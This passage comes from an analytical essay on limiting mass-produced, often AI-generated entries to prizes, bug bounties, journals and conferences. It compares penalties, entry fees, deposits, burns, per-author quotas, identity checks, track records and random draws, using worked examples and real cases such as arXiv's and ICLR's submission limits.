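| 60% | $295 | $247 |

The penalty raises the break-even point from 1% to about 20%, while a researcher who has good evidence loses little.

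A penalty can be too harsh. If a valid report is worth $2,000 to the company after it has paid the reward, and judging any report costs $100, the company gains on average from every report with more than a 5% chance of being valid. A $21 penalty puts the reporter's break-even point at the same 5%. A $120 penalty would also deter uncertain reports that are worth judging.

The penalty works only if entrants can estimate their own chances and cannot escape the loss. HackerOne's reputation scale, which adds 7 points for a success and deducts 5 for a failure, breaks even at a 42% chance of success, but newcomers can escape the loss by opening another account. An organiser therefore needs to hold something of value, such as a deposit or access that depends on a track record. Judges also need to be reliable, or they will penalise honest entrants by mistake.

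One of the AI Cyber Challenge's two penalties for inaccuracy reduced a team's total on each project according to the share of its submissions that were accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that a team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, while one with 50% lost 6% of its points and one with 40% lost 13%. This left plenty of room for guessing. Suppose a team had ten correct submissions worth 5 points each and added ten guesses. If all the guesses were wrong, it would lose 3 of its 50 points, but if even one was right, it would come out ahead. The organisers wanted teams to experiment, and checking a wrong answer used mainly computing time. A bounty with human judges would need a stricter penalty.

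Even this mild rule changed the ranking. Theori's system had 227.0 points before penalties, against 220.0 for Trail of Bits. Fewer than a third of Theori's patches were accurate, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few projects. Theori's system lost 16.3 points to the penalty and fell to third place.

Wrong bundles carried a much stronger penalty. If a correct bundle earns 7 points and a wrong one loses 7, submitting a bundle raises a team's expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. Teams mostly linked findings that their systems had already produced together, such as an input and the patch made from it, and 91 of 99 bundles were correct.

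### Where the approach runs into trouble

Requiring checkable entries favours problems that are easy to specify. The AI Cyber Challenge was meant to advance the technology, but most of the gap in scores came from whether systems kept running. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the leading systems. Many questions in AI alignment would be harder still to turn into a test. An organiser can still require that code runs and numbers reproduce, so that judges can spend their time on what the results mean. The organiser can also delay entries without such evidence instead of refusing them. Under Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), a reporter needs a simple, reproducible test case to earn a reward for a flaw in the Firefox browser, and reports without credible evidence get a much lower priority. That partly answers Ellis's objection to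 turning away real flaws, although a low-priority report may wait a long time.

AI agents can also produce the required evidence with little effort. This matters little when only a true claim can pass the test, because an exploit that works is a valid finding however it was made. But such a test doesn't stop duplicates. Mozilla now reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find a new flaw, after outside researchers raced them to the same results. Torvalds asks people who find Linux bugs with AI to write a patch as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. A correct patch saves the maintainers work, but the 38% and 46% error rates among patches that passed every check suggest that each one needs careful reading. Videos and structured summaries are more vulnerable because agents can increasingly produce convincing ones for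 false claims.

Another weakness of hidden tests is that every score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a test has 400 yes-or-no questions and an entrant's program gets 80% of such questions right on average. The standard deviation of its score is 2 percentage points. If the entrant submits 100 versions that are no better, with independent errors, the highest score will be about 85% by luck alone. An entrant who sees exact scores can even learn every answer in about 400 submissions, by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises. This would be tedious for a person but is easy for an agent.

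The organiser can slow the leak by limiting the number of scored attempts and rounding the published scores. It is more effective to have each entrant choose one version, then decide the winner on a second hidden test whose scores nobody has seen. The program that scored 85% by luck would then be expected to score 80%. Publishing the final scores leaks information about the second test too, so an annual prize needs new questions each year.

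## Charging for entry: fees, deposits and burns

A charge on every entry works even on strangers, who can't avoid it by opening another account.

### When entering is worth the money

Suppose a prize pays *V*, an entry costs *c* to produce and has a chance *p* of winning, and the organiser charges a fee *f*. Someone who cares only about money enters when

*pV* > *c* + *f*.

A mass-produced entry with a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning a $100,000 prize is worth $20 on average. If it cost $5 to make, its sender gains $15 on average when entry is free but loses $10 when there is a $25 fee. A serious entry with a 1 in 50 chance is worth $2,000, so the same fee takes about 1% of its value and is unlikely to deter its author.

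The fee has to grow with the prize. With a $1 million prize, the 1 in 5,000 chance of winning would be worth $200, and a $25 fee would no longer stop mass-produced entries.

An entry's chance of winning also depends on how many others enter and how good they are. When a fee drives some weak entries away, the rest may become more likely to win, and so worth sending. In the extreme case where every entry has the same chance, adding a $25 fee to the $5 production cost lowers the ceiling from 20,000 entries to about 3,300, and lowering it to 200 would take a $495 fee. A small fee works better when judges can usually recognise weak entries, because a weak entry can then win only if a judge makes a mistake, and having fewer rivals doesn't make that much more likely.

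In a bounty, the chance of success an entrant needs to break even doesn't depend on the number of rivals. In the earlier example of a $500 reward and a $5 production cost, a submission needs a 6% chance of being valid to break even with a $25 fee, up from 1% without one.

A reasonable starting point for the fee is the cost of judging one more entry. Suppose judges cost $100 an hour, triage takes five minutes, and one entry in ten then gets a two-hour reading. The average entry costs about $28 to judge, so a fee of that size keeps out entries that are worth less to their senders than they cost the organiser. Munger's *Peer Review 2027* describes such charges as a way to shift some of the evaluation to authors, who must decide whether a paper is worth sending.

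### Overconfident entrants and poor ones

The formula depends on what entrants believe about their chances, and many are too optimistic. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 25% of papers were accepted. Someone who overrated a 1 in 5,000 chance by the same factor would think the mass-produced entry was worth $56 and would pay the $25 fee. People who send hundreds of entries will probably notice that they keep losing money, but someone who enters once has no such experience. A fee therefore deters bulk senders more than it deters hopeful amateurs.

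A strong entrant may also be unable to pay. The serious entry is worth $2,000 on average, but its author has a 98% chance of winning nothing. Someone who earns $5 a day would be risking five days' income.

Even among people who can pay, a fee selects those who value the attempt most. Fourie (2026) points out in *The Price of Submission* that these people will have the best papers only if people with better papers also tend to value an attempt more. An author who needs a publication to keep a job might pay to submit a weak paper, while an author with a secure job might not bother paying to submit a good one.

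### Comparing fees, deposits and burns

A deposit can cost spammers much more than honest entrants. Suppose the organiser takes $100 from each entrant and returns it unless the judges decide the entry was made in bad faith. An honest entrant with a 10% risk of wrongly losing the deposit pays $10 on average, while a spammer with a 98% risk of losing it pays $98.

| Charge of $100 | Average cost to the honest entrant | Average cost to the spammer | Who gains |
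|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | $100 | $100 | The organiser |
| Deposit, organiser keeps forfeits | $10 | $98 | The organiser, from each forfeit |
| Deposit, organiser burns forfeits | $10 | $98 | Nobody |
| Burn on entry | $100 | $100 | Nobody |

A deposit has the same advantage over a fee in a bounty. A $120 deposit that the reporter loses on any invalid report works like the $120 penalty in the earlier example. A fee would need to be $95 to set the same break-even chance of 20%, and a researcher with a 60% chance of being right would then expect to gain $200, compared with $247 under the deposit.

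However, the deposit requires a verdict on every entry, and it deters less when judges miss bad ones. For the $100,000 prize, a $25 deposit is enough to stop the mass-produced entry if judges catch it 98% of the time. If they catch it only 30% of the time, the deposit costs its sender $7.50 on average, and entering pays again. The deposit would then have to exceed $50, and honest entrants would need that much cash on hand. As AI entries get harder to tell from honest mistakes, "good faith" becomes a poor test. The organiser is safer listing the grounds for forfeiture in the call, such as a proof of concept that doesn't run, invented references, or repeated copies of the same entry from one sender.

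Forfeits also lead to disputes. If a judge who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on an appeal over a $25 deposit, the appeal costs $50, twice the deposit.

An organiser who keeps forfeited deposits earns money by rejecting people. With 1,000 entrants and a $100 deposit, rejecting another 5% for bad faith would bring in $5,000. Rejected entrants can't know whether the money influenced the decision. Giving the money to the judges would be worse, since they make the decision. A burn removes the motive because the money goes to no one. Sending forfeited deposits to a charity named in the call does much the same without cryptocurrency, provided the organiser has no stake in the charity.

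An ordinary entry fee creates the opposite temptation, because the organiser earns nothing extra by rejecting an entry but gains from attracting more of them, however hopeless. At $25 each, 4,000 entries would pay for the $100,000 prize fund. *The productivity shock coming to academic publishing* (2026), a blog post, says a flood of AI-written papers could be very profitable for economics journals, whose average fee it gives as $112.

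Unlike burns, fees can pay for judging. Fourie calculates how much they can pay per review by dividing the fee by the average number of completed reviews per submission. If a prize charges $25 and sends one entry in ten to two judges, each entry generates 0.2 full reviews on average, so the fees could pay $125 per review, or less if some of the money had to cover triage.

The timing of payment also matters. If the organiser deducts the fee from the winner's prize, losers pay nothing and the fee deters almost nobody. Billing everyone later, win or lose, helps people who are short of cash now, but it is hardly possible to collect from anonymous entrants. Fourie also warns against refunding authors whose papers an editor rejects without outside review. Each author's expected price then varies with how likely they think such a rejection is. In a prize contest, that rule would refund the entrants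 the organiser wants to discourage.

Processing costs use up much of a very small charge. A literary magazine that charges a $3 fee through the submission service Submittable receives $1.86, according to Lit Hub's *The Rise of the Submission Industrial Complex*.

### Who charges already

The Ethereum Foundation takes its small burn in ether, Ethereum's currency, and describes it as a measure against spam. The payment unlocks the submission form for a limited time. It is not refunded, so a researcher who reports a real flaw loses the money too, though the reward should be far larger. Firedancer, a program for running the Solana blockchain, had a similar rule in October 2026, with a burn of 1 SOL, Solana's currency, for each report. The deterrent effect of a burn fixed in cryptocurrency rises and falls with the currency's price.

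A flat burn deters false claims of low-severity flaws much better than false claims of critical ones. The Ethereum Foundation's *Bug bounty* offers up to $2,000 for a low-severity flaw and up to $1 million for a critical one. Suppose a burn is worth $20 and the report costs nothing to write. At the maximum rewards, a low-severity claim breaks even if it has a 1% chance of being valid, while a critical claim needs only a 1 in 50,000 chance. Keeping the break-even point at 1% for critical claims would take a $10,000 burn, which few researchers could afford, so the program has to rely mostly on its required proof of concept to keep out false critical claims.

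Journals have charged for submissions for much longer. In July 2026 Fourie used AI agents to check the fees of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers. He found that 113 (22.6%) charge a fee, with a median of $143. Of the top 50 journals, 68% charge, compared with 2% of the bottom 50. A second automated check of 146 journals disagreed with the first in five cases about whether a fee existed.

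Journals that changed their fees mostly raised them. Of 66 journals that Fourie could match to a 2019 list, 23 had raised their fee, one had lowered it, two had dropped it and one had introduced a fee. Among literary magazines, the most popular are more likely to charge writers. Lit Hub reports that 56% of the 100 most popular magazines charge, compared with about 13% of all the magazines it tracks.

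This pattern fits the entry formula, since a place in a leading journal is worth more and so attracts more hopeless submissions. It doesn't show that the fees filter out such papers, or even that editors set them for that purpose. About a third of the journals published by Elsevier and Wiley charge, but only 3% of Springer Nature's do, so whether a journal charges clearly depends partly on its publisher. The Royal Economic Society's *Submission fee policy* attributes the Economic Journal's fee, introduced in 2019, to higher operating costs.

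California Management Review's fee is more clearly meant to control volume. The journal began charging on 1 September 2026, citing a sharp increase in manuscripts, and said its existing caps on submissions had not been enough, according to Lawford.

The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI tried a more selective charge in 2026. Under its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), a paper was free if none of its authors appeared on any other submission, and cost $100 otherwise. An author with 20 papers would have generated $2,000 in fees. The proceeds went to supporting reviewers. This rule targets bulk submission without charging most newcomers, but it works only if the conference knows who the authors are. An anonymous prize entrant could avoid the fee by submitting each entry under a new name.

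### What fees have done to the number of entries

There is no good before-and-after evidence on whether fees reduce a flood of submissions. Fourie's census records prices but not how authors responded to them. He notes that journals' records from before and after a fee change could show how many papers arrived, how many got past the editor and where discouraged authors sent their papers instead, but nobody has assembled such records.

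The closest case is the journal *Management Science*, which introduced a $79 fee on 1 August 2025. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana et al., 2026) reports that the journal's submissions rose 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025. The fee did not stop the growth, but the annual totals are a poor test of its effect, because it applied for only five months of 2025 and AI was increasing submissions to other journals at the same time. Submissions might have risen even faster without it.

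The fee was also easy to avoid. According to Management Science's *Submission Fee FAQ*, the journal waives it for members of its publishing society, authors in poorer countries and anyone who says they can't afford it. The journal charged the fee to fund checks of authors' data and code, and did not expect it to discourage submissions.

The Ethereum Foundation's experience is just as hard to interpret. On its submission form, the foundation asks for the burn and warns that replies will take several days because of a large increase in reports. It may have introduced the burn in response to that increase, or the increase may have continued despite the burn. Nobody can tell which without weekly report counts from before and after the change.

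An organiser that introduces a charge could supply the missing evidence if it recorded entries and verdicts for some months beforehand and kept its other rules the same. If it started requiring proof at the same time as payment, for example, it could not separate the two effects. A bounty programme could get better evidence by charging a randomly chosen half of new reporters at first, although those who had to pay might reasonably complain.

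### What theory recommends

Making entrants wait can discourage entries, as a fee does. *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (Cotton 2013) models an editor who wants the best possible articles but has limited refereeing time. In the model, authors differ in how much they mind paying and how much they mind waiting, and the editor does best by combining a moderate fee with a moderate delay.

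Cotton's *Online supplement for "On submission fees and response times in academic publishing"* models authors who each have one article and a rough private idea of its quality. An author submits if the chance of acceptance times the benefit of publication is at least as large as the burden of the fee and the delay. Some authors mind both paying and waiting, some mind only one, and some mind neither. If the editor uses a fee alone, authors who don't mind paying submit even hopeless articles. Adding a short delay deters those who dislike waiting from submitting their worst articles. The editor can then lower the fee, which brings back better articles from authors who had found it too expensive.

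The supplement also shows that charges improve the journal only because refereeing time is limited. If it were unlimited, the editor would get better articles by charging nothing, because more submissions would include more good ones. A fee should therefore be no higher than needed to keep submissions within what referees can handle. However, the model assumes that the editor sees the true quality of every submission, so weak articles never get in by luck. Weak entrants have more reason to pay when judges are as inconsistent as those at NeurIPS.

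Fees and delays also favour different people. *An Application Game with Fees and Time Costs* extends the same idea to other kinds of application, and considers a permit that both rich and poor people want. Abolishing the fee helps poor applicants and harms rich ones, while abolishing the red tape does the reverse. Either change leaves the office that issues the permits worse off. For journals, the paper finds that relying on delay instead of higher fees favours authors with permanent jobs and lowers the journal's quality.

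In Fourie's model, waiting also deters submissions, as a fee does. In the simplest version, authors' chances of acceptance are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A journal that can review only half of the papers it might get then has to charge half of the extra value an author gets from publishing there rather than in the next-best journal. If avoiding the wait is worth a quarter of that extra value to the author, the fee needs to be only another quarter. A journal with a low fee may therefore be badly overloaded, with long waits keeping submissions down.

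Delay is a weaker deterrent for prizes than for journals. It deters journal authors because they usually can't submit a paper elsewhere until the journal decides. Prize entrants all wait for the same result, and someone running AI agents can enter other contests in the meantime. Long forms are no better, since an agent can fill them in. Having to pay is one of the few deterrents that AI doesn't weaken.

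*One Prompt, One Paper* (Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, 2026) derives the best fees and reviewing capacity for a journal as AI submissions grow. According to Achim's summary, it shows that optimally chosen fees can prevent the increase from reducing welfare. To choose such a fee, an editor would need a good idea of how much authors value an attempt and how many of them a given fee would stop. Fourie's review of the available data suggests that no editor knows this.

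Atasu's *AI and publication commons* (2026) goes further and considers charging extra for AI use. If the journal can observe that use, the best outcome in the model combines a submission fee, an AI fee and pay for reviewers. If it can't, the journal in the model offers a separate track that AI-assisted authors can choose. The second case is the realistic one for contests, which have had a lot of trouble establishing who made an entry.

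### Entries that move to the next queue

A fee can shorten one journal's queue without reducing the total amount of reviewing. Rejected or discouraged authors usually send the paper to another journal, which has to find reviewers for it. Fourie concludes that a fee reduces total reviewing only if it makes authors give up, try fewer journals, or move to journals that use fewer reviews per paper.

Suppose there are five journals and half of rejected papers go on to the next one. A hundred papers then lead to about 194 submissions. If half of the authors who would have resubmitted give up because of a fee, the total falls to about 133. If the fee only makes authors skip one journal for an identical one, it doesn't reduce reviewing.

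A foundation that sponsors several research prizes would do better to charge the same entry fee for all of them, because a fee at one could send weak entries to the others. This hardly matters for a company running a single bounty, since a false report about its software is no use to anyone else.

Fourie's result depends on authors submitting to one journal at a time. If the same work can be entered in several prize contests at once, a bulk sender will already have entered the free ones, so a fee at one contest doesn't send extra entries to the others.

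### Exclusion and waivers

Lit Hub objects that magazines' fees filter writers by ability to pay rather than quality. Fourie cites research in accounting and finance finding that submission fees narrow the choice of journals for authors with fewer resources. The problem grows as entries become easier to produce, because the organiser has to keep raising the fee to keep the workload steady. Lawford shows that this can eventually price some authors out.

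The usual way to avoid excluding people who can't afford a fee is to offer a waiver. Fourie counted 88 economics journals with a waiver for authors in low-income countries and 18 with a student rate, so running one is evidently manageable. But if nobody checks the claims, anyone willing to lie can enter for free. At Management Science, authors claim a waiver by ticking a box, and the journal doesn't verify the claim at submission, according to its *Submission Fee Waivers*. This may work for academics, who submit under their own names and have careers to protect, but an anonymous sender with AI agents risks nothing by ticking the box every time.

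Suppose 100 people each want to send 50 mass-produced entries, and a fee stops all but ten, who get waivers by falsely claiming hardship. The organiser still receives 500 worthless entries. Limiting each person to one free entry would cut that to ten, if the organiser can recognise people who come back under other names. Checking hardship claims would also help, but it takes staff time and requires poor entrants to produce documents that rich ones don't need.

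A waiver raises judging costs as well as reducing fee income, because it attracts people who would otherwise have stayed away and judges have to read their entries too. Fourie adds that a waiver raises the average quality of entries only if the people it attracts are better than those already entering. That is plausible for a research prize that wants ideas from talented people in poor countries, but his data can't confirm it.

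For a prize with public registration, giving everyone one free entry and charging for the rest seems fairer than asking people to prove that they are poor. Most honest entrants would pay nothing, but this would do little about a large crowd of people who send one weak entry each.

### Charging people who report flaws

Security researchers have more reason to resent a charge, because many reports are a favour to the company that receives them. Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, argues for deposits anyway in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. He writes that his company has spent a great deal of engineering time on worthless AI reports. The bounty platforms filter out many of them but have to forward the ones they lack the expertise to assess.

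A reader commenting on Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* proposed a similar scheme: curl would charge a small fee for each report and return it along with the reward. The reader reasoned that people who had reproduced a flaw themselves would pay confidently.

The fairness of a refundable charge depends on what earns the refund. If curl had given refunds only for security flaws in 2026, senders would have lost their money on about 85% of reports, including the 43% of all reports that described ordinary bugs. Refunds for any real bug would have covered nearly 60% of reports.

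curl no longer pays rewards, so a charge there would make even a correct report a financial loss. The entry formula has nothing on its left side except goodwill and reputation, and a fee could easily outweigh both. Charging makes more sense when the reporter is asking for money. A company could require a deposit from people who want a reward and keep a free route for those who don't, reading the free reports later unless they include a working proof. Anyone who can't pay or refuses to can then still warn the company, although it will have to keep some staff time for a free queue that may also fill up.

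### The law on paid contests

Charging for entry can make a contest count as gambling under the law. In the United States, a contest that charges for entry and awards a prize by chance is generally an illegal lottery. Contests of skill usually don't count as lotteries, but some states restrict entry fees for them too, and other countries have their own rules.

Published criteria and qualified judges help to show that skill decides the result. Very noisy judging could weaken that defence, particularly if thousands of similar entries compete for one award. Companies that run prize draws often stay within the law by offering a free way to enter, but this would undermine a fee meant to limit entries, just as an unchecked waiver would.

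Deposits and burns don't necessarily avoid the legal problem with fees. An entrant who may lose a deposit has still put money at risk, and a burn costs the entrant just as much even though the organiser receives nothing. Some countries also restrict the use of cryptocurrency. An organiser should get legal advice on the payment and refund rules before publishing the call, because dropping a fee halfway through would be unfair to those who had already paid and would let in the entries the fee was meant to stop.

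## Limiting entries per person: quotas, identity and track record

Unlike a fee, a quota costs honest entrants no money, and anyone with more entries than slots has to decide which ones are best.

### Entrants as the first judges

Lawford models this for journals. An author has *M* finished manuscripts and may submit *K* of them. The value of each manuscript is a random number between 0 and 1, and the author can rank them correctly. Without a limit, the author submits everything, and the average value is 0.50. Under the quota, the author submits the best *K*, whose average value is

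1 − (*K* + 1)/(2(*M* + 1)).

Ten random values are, on average, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so the best is about 10/11 and the second best about 9/11. With two slots for ten manuscripts, the best two average 0.86, and the journal has a fifth as many papers to review.

If AI lets the same author write 100 manuscripts, the journal still receives two, and their average rises to 0.985. Another manuscript can't make the selection worse, because the author submits it only if it is better than one of the current two.

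The quota doesn't turn weak authors into strong ones, though. Somebody with 1,000 worthless entries will still fill both slots, because submitting is free.

### When a quota beats a fee

A journal could get the same number of papers by charging a fee. In the example with ten manuscripts, it would set the fee so that authors submit only manuscripts worth more than 0.8, an average of two each. The average value is then 0.90, higher than under the quota. An author with four excellent manuscripts submits all four and an author with none submits none, whereas the quota gives each of them two slots.

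But this assumes that the fee deters everyone equally. Suppose half the authors hardly notice it and submit any paper worth more than 0.65, while the other half submit only papers worth more than 0.95. The journal still gets two papers per author, but most come from the first group and many are mediocre. The average value falls to 0.84, below the quota's 0.86.

Lawford derives the general condition. Let σ² be the variance of these cut-offs across authors, and γ the covariance between an author's cut-off and the general quality of that author's work. The quota does at least as well as the fee when

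σ² + 2γ ≥ *K*(*M* − *K*)/(*M*²(*M* + 1)).

For two slots and ten manuscripts, the right-hand side is 0.0145. If cut-offs are unrelated to quality, a standard deviation of 0.12 is enough. In the simplest version of the model, the quota works better than the fee if half of the authors mind the fee at least 36% more than the other half. A smaller difference is enough if the people with the best work also find it hardest to pay, and a larger one is needed if they have rich employers.

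When manuscripts are abundant, a fee can also exclude some authors entirely. Suppose half of the authors mind a fee 1.5 times as much as the rest. As everyone produces more, the journal has to keep raising the fee to hold submissions at an average of two per author. Once each author has twelve manuscripts, even a perfect one isn't worth the fee to the more sensitive half, so they submit nothing and the others submit four each. The average value is 0.83, compared with 0.88 under the quota. With many more manuscripts, the two averages converge, but half of the authors are still excluded. This result depends on a limit to how much a manuscript can be worth, which also exists for prize entries because nobody can win more than the purse.

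Lawford suggests that fees and quotas may work well together, because the fee discourages weak submissions and the quota stops anyone from sending an extreme number.

### Whether entrants know their best work

If authors ranked their manuscripts at random, a quota would still reduce the load, but the average value would fall back to 0.50. Authors don't need a realistic idea of their chances, though, because one who overrates every manuscript by the same amount still submits the right two.

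The best evidence that authors can do this comes from ICML, a machine-learning conference. Su and colleagues (2026), whom Lawford cites, found that authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. ICML now flags a paper for an area chair's attention if the author's ranking and the reviewers' scores disagree strongly.

The rankings are far from perfect, because co-authors at NeurIPS disagreed about a third of the time over which of their papers was better. ICML authors had also presumably worked on the papers they ranked, whereas someone whose agents produced 200 essays overnight may not have read them and might ask an AI model to choose. Entrants also pick the entry they think is most likely to win. If the judges are known to like polish, a quota will bring in each person's most polished entry, which may not be the best one.

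### Limits already in force

arXiv's limit of two papers a month per submitter took effect on 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. It had received 40,363 papers in September, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and those papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors sent many poor papers and took up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to look at them too.

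arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month under the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but because October is a day longer, the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month can't show whether the limit failed, since submissions might have risen further without it. But a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so a group of five can still submit ten papers a month by taking turns.

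Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) closes that gap by charging every author of a paper. Its rule comes from Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, who wanted to avoid treating a paper with nine authors as if each had written it alone. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, someone who writes alone may submit two papers a year, and someone who always writes in groups of nine may submit nine. Shah's formula fills in the rest. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2, and a paper costs every one of its authors the same amount:

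| Authors on the paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 |

Every author on a paper needs enough budget left to submit it, and papers that editors reject without review also count against the budget. Reviewers and editors get double the budget, which rewards them for adding to the journal's judging capacity.

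If a paper uses less of each author's quota when it has more authors, authors have a reason to add names. Shah measures the gain with an established formula for credit, under which the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*) of the credit. If the quota used per author falls no faster than that as names are added, a lead author can't gain total credit by adding them. Under TMLR's rules it falls faster, so a lead author who adds eight names to every paper can earn about 3.2 papers' worth of credit a year instead of 2, but needs eight colleagues who are willing to use their own quotas.

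A prize organiser should be stricter than TMLR and count a team's entry in full against every member's quota. Adding names to a paper reduces each author's credit, but someone who lends a name to a prize entry can privately agree to take none of the money.

Counting in full causes a problem when entrants belong to many teams, because a professor who reaches the limit may block a student's only paper. The number of papers lost also depends on which ones the organiser removes. If two authors are each one paper over the limit and share a paper, removing the shared paper brings both within the limit, while removing a separate paper for each loses two. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes a method for conferences to keep as many papers as possible, and reports up to 19% fewer unnecessary rejections in eleven years of ICLR data.

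For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows nobody to be an author of more than 20 papers, compared with five at STOC. Authors who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 papers the year before, and that none of them had more than 20 accepted. The organisers don't consider 20 a reasonable number, but worried that a lower limit would hurt junior researchers, who can't control how many papers their supervisors join.

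The rule for new authors affects more people. In 2026, ICLR rejected without review a quarter of the papers that had no qualified reviewer among their authors. It accepted the rest about half as often as papers whose authors were on the reviewing committee. About 40% of the papers with no qualified reviewer had authors who had submitted several of them. Some papers in this group were excellent, so the organisers still allow each author to submit one. They acknowledge that the rule gives qualified reviewers an incentive to sell "gift authorships" on papers they didn't work on.

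ICLR also publishes the names of all authors at the end of the process, even on rejected papers. This gives people with careers to protect a reason to hold back weak work, whatever the submission limit.

### What simulated limits do

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated limits like these using a model of NeurIPS reviewing. Each simulated author has an ability that partly predicts the quality of their papers, and the conference runs for three cycles so that some authors build up a record. They tested ICLR's rule for new authors, a stricter rule that admits a paper only if at least one of its authors has had a paper accepted before, and a limit of two papers per lead author. "Best papers" in the table are the top 3% of all papers written.

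| Limit | Papers submitted | Best papers submitted | Best papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 91% | – |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 96.4% | 97% | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 90.2% | 90% | 84% | 68% |
| Two per lead author | 75.6% | 94% | 89% | 29% |

ICLR's rule blocks 3.6% of papers and saves about 4% of reviewing hours. The newest authors make up 29% of the pool but lead 76% of the blocked papers, which are as good on average as the papers the rule lets through. In the model, past acceptance is a weak indicator of quality because reviewers were so inconsistent. Authors with a past acceptance are only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than those without one.

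The limit of two papers per author saves 24% of the reviewing hours. It also raises the average quality of submissions, because the papers that authors hold back are worse than average. Still, about 6% of the best papers never reach a reviewer, since some authors have three good ones. The share of the best papers accepted falls by only two percentage points, partly because those that remain face less competition. A prize with one winner would lose the winning entry entirely if it was someone's third choice.

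The model assumes that authors judge their own papers much more accurately than a reviewer does, which favours the limit of two. It also assumes that newcomers have the same range of ability as everyone else, which counts against ICLR's rule. ICLR's own figures suggest that papers without a qualified reviewer are weaker on average, so the rule probably selects better in practice than in the simulation. The model also leaves out authors who mass-produce papers with AI, the people the limits are mainly meant to stop. Arbuzov and colleagues would rather leave entry open and judge papers in stages.

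### One person, many accounts

Suppose 300 people each send one entry to a prize and 20 bulk senders each send 200, for a total of 4,300. A limit of two per account cuts this to 340 at most. If each bulk sender opens 100 accounts, the total returns to 4,300. Computer scientists call this tactic, in which one person poses as many, a Sybil attack. AI agents can do most of the work of opening and running the accounts.

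A quota therefore deters bulk senders only as much as a new account costs them. In the earlier example of a $100,000 prize, each mass-produced entry earned its sender $15 on average after production costs. With a limit of two entries per account, an account would have to cost more than $30 to make such entries unprofitable, but an email address costs almost nothing.

TMLR can enforce its limit because every author needs a profile on the reviewing site OpenReview, and anyone caught with duplicate accounts may be banned for life. That threat is serious for academics, who need to publish under their own names, but it means little to an anonymous entrant.

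The eligibility check before payment doesn't reveal that the winner also controlled 99 losing accounts. To enforce a quota, the organiser has to ask everyone at registration for something hard to duplicate, such as an identity document or a bank account. If each check costs $3, verifying 5,000 people costs $15,000, which would pay for 150 hours of judging at $100 an hour.

HackerOne lets researchers verify their identity with an official document, and some programmes accept only people who have done so. Companies have begun to run stricter background checks in response to the flood of reports, according to AI Directory's *AI generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs*, which summarises a Financial Times article. A platform can do the checking itself and show the client only a username, which matters to security researchers who use pseudonyms for fear of legal threats.

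Identity checks also exclude honest people who lack an accepted document, and someone who wants to send many entries can pay others to register and hand over their accounts. Even a perfect check would not stop 5,000 real people from each sending one AI-written entry.

### Letting track record decide

An organiser can allow more entries from people whose past entries were good. HackerOne calculates each researcher's average reputation points per report, which it calls Signal. Its clients can set a minimum Signal and allow researchers below it only a few trial reports. A valid report earns 7 points and an invalid one loses 5, so someone whose reports are valid half the time averages 1 point. If these were the only possible scores, a minimum of 1 would restrict anyone with more invalid reports than valid ones.

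A record is much more informative when it covers several entries. Suppose 60% of strong researchers' reports are valid, compared with 5% of weak researchers' reports. A rule requiring one valid report out of one would pass 60% of the strong researchers and 5% of the weak ones. Requiring three valid reports out of five would pass 68% of the strong researchers and about 0.1% of the weak ones. Bug reports suit this approach better than conference papers because the verdicts are more reliable and active researchers receive many of them.

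Judges still have to read the trial reports. If a weak researcher opens 100 accounts and sends five reports from each, the judges have 500 to read, even though the chance that at least one account will pass is only about 11%. The organiser needs a separate weekly limit on the trial reports it reads, and can then review entries from people with good records in another queue.

From 2027, the Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory (JPART) will allow each author three submissions a year, but an author who has had two rejected without review can't submit a third. This rule uses an author's track record but needs little history, so it can work from their first year. JPART describes the cap as a one-year pilot and will review it in June 2027.

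Invitation-only programmes restrict entry the most. On HackerOne, only invited researchers can see a private programme and report to it, so the company knows roughly how many people might send something. That suits a bounty that already gets most of its value from a few regulars, as curl's did. But an organiser who excludes newcomers has to find another way to replace regulars who leave. GitHub limits newcomers instead of excluding them. A prize meant to discover unknown talent has little use for track records, except perhaps to decide who may send a second entry.

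### Drawing lots

When there are more entries than the judges can read and the organiser has no quick, trustworthy way to rank them, it can draw lots to decide which ones are read. This takes almost no effort and favours nobody, but it doesn't pick out the valid entries, so their share among the entries read is, on average, the same as among all those submitted.

Suppose 50 of 5,000 entries are strong and the judges can read only 200, chosen at random. Those 200 will include two strong entries on average, and none about 13% of the time. If the judges could read everything and the 50 strong entries had equal chances, each would have a 1 in 50 chance of winning. The draw lowers that only to about 1 in 57, because a strong entry that gets drawn faces little competition. The sponsor loses far more, since it gets the best of about two strong entries instead of the best of 50.

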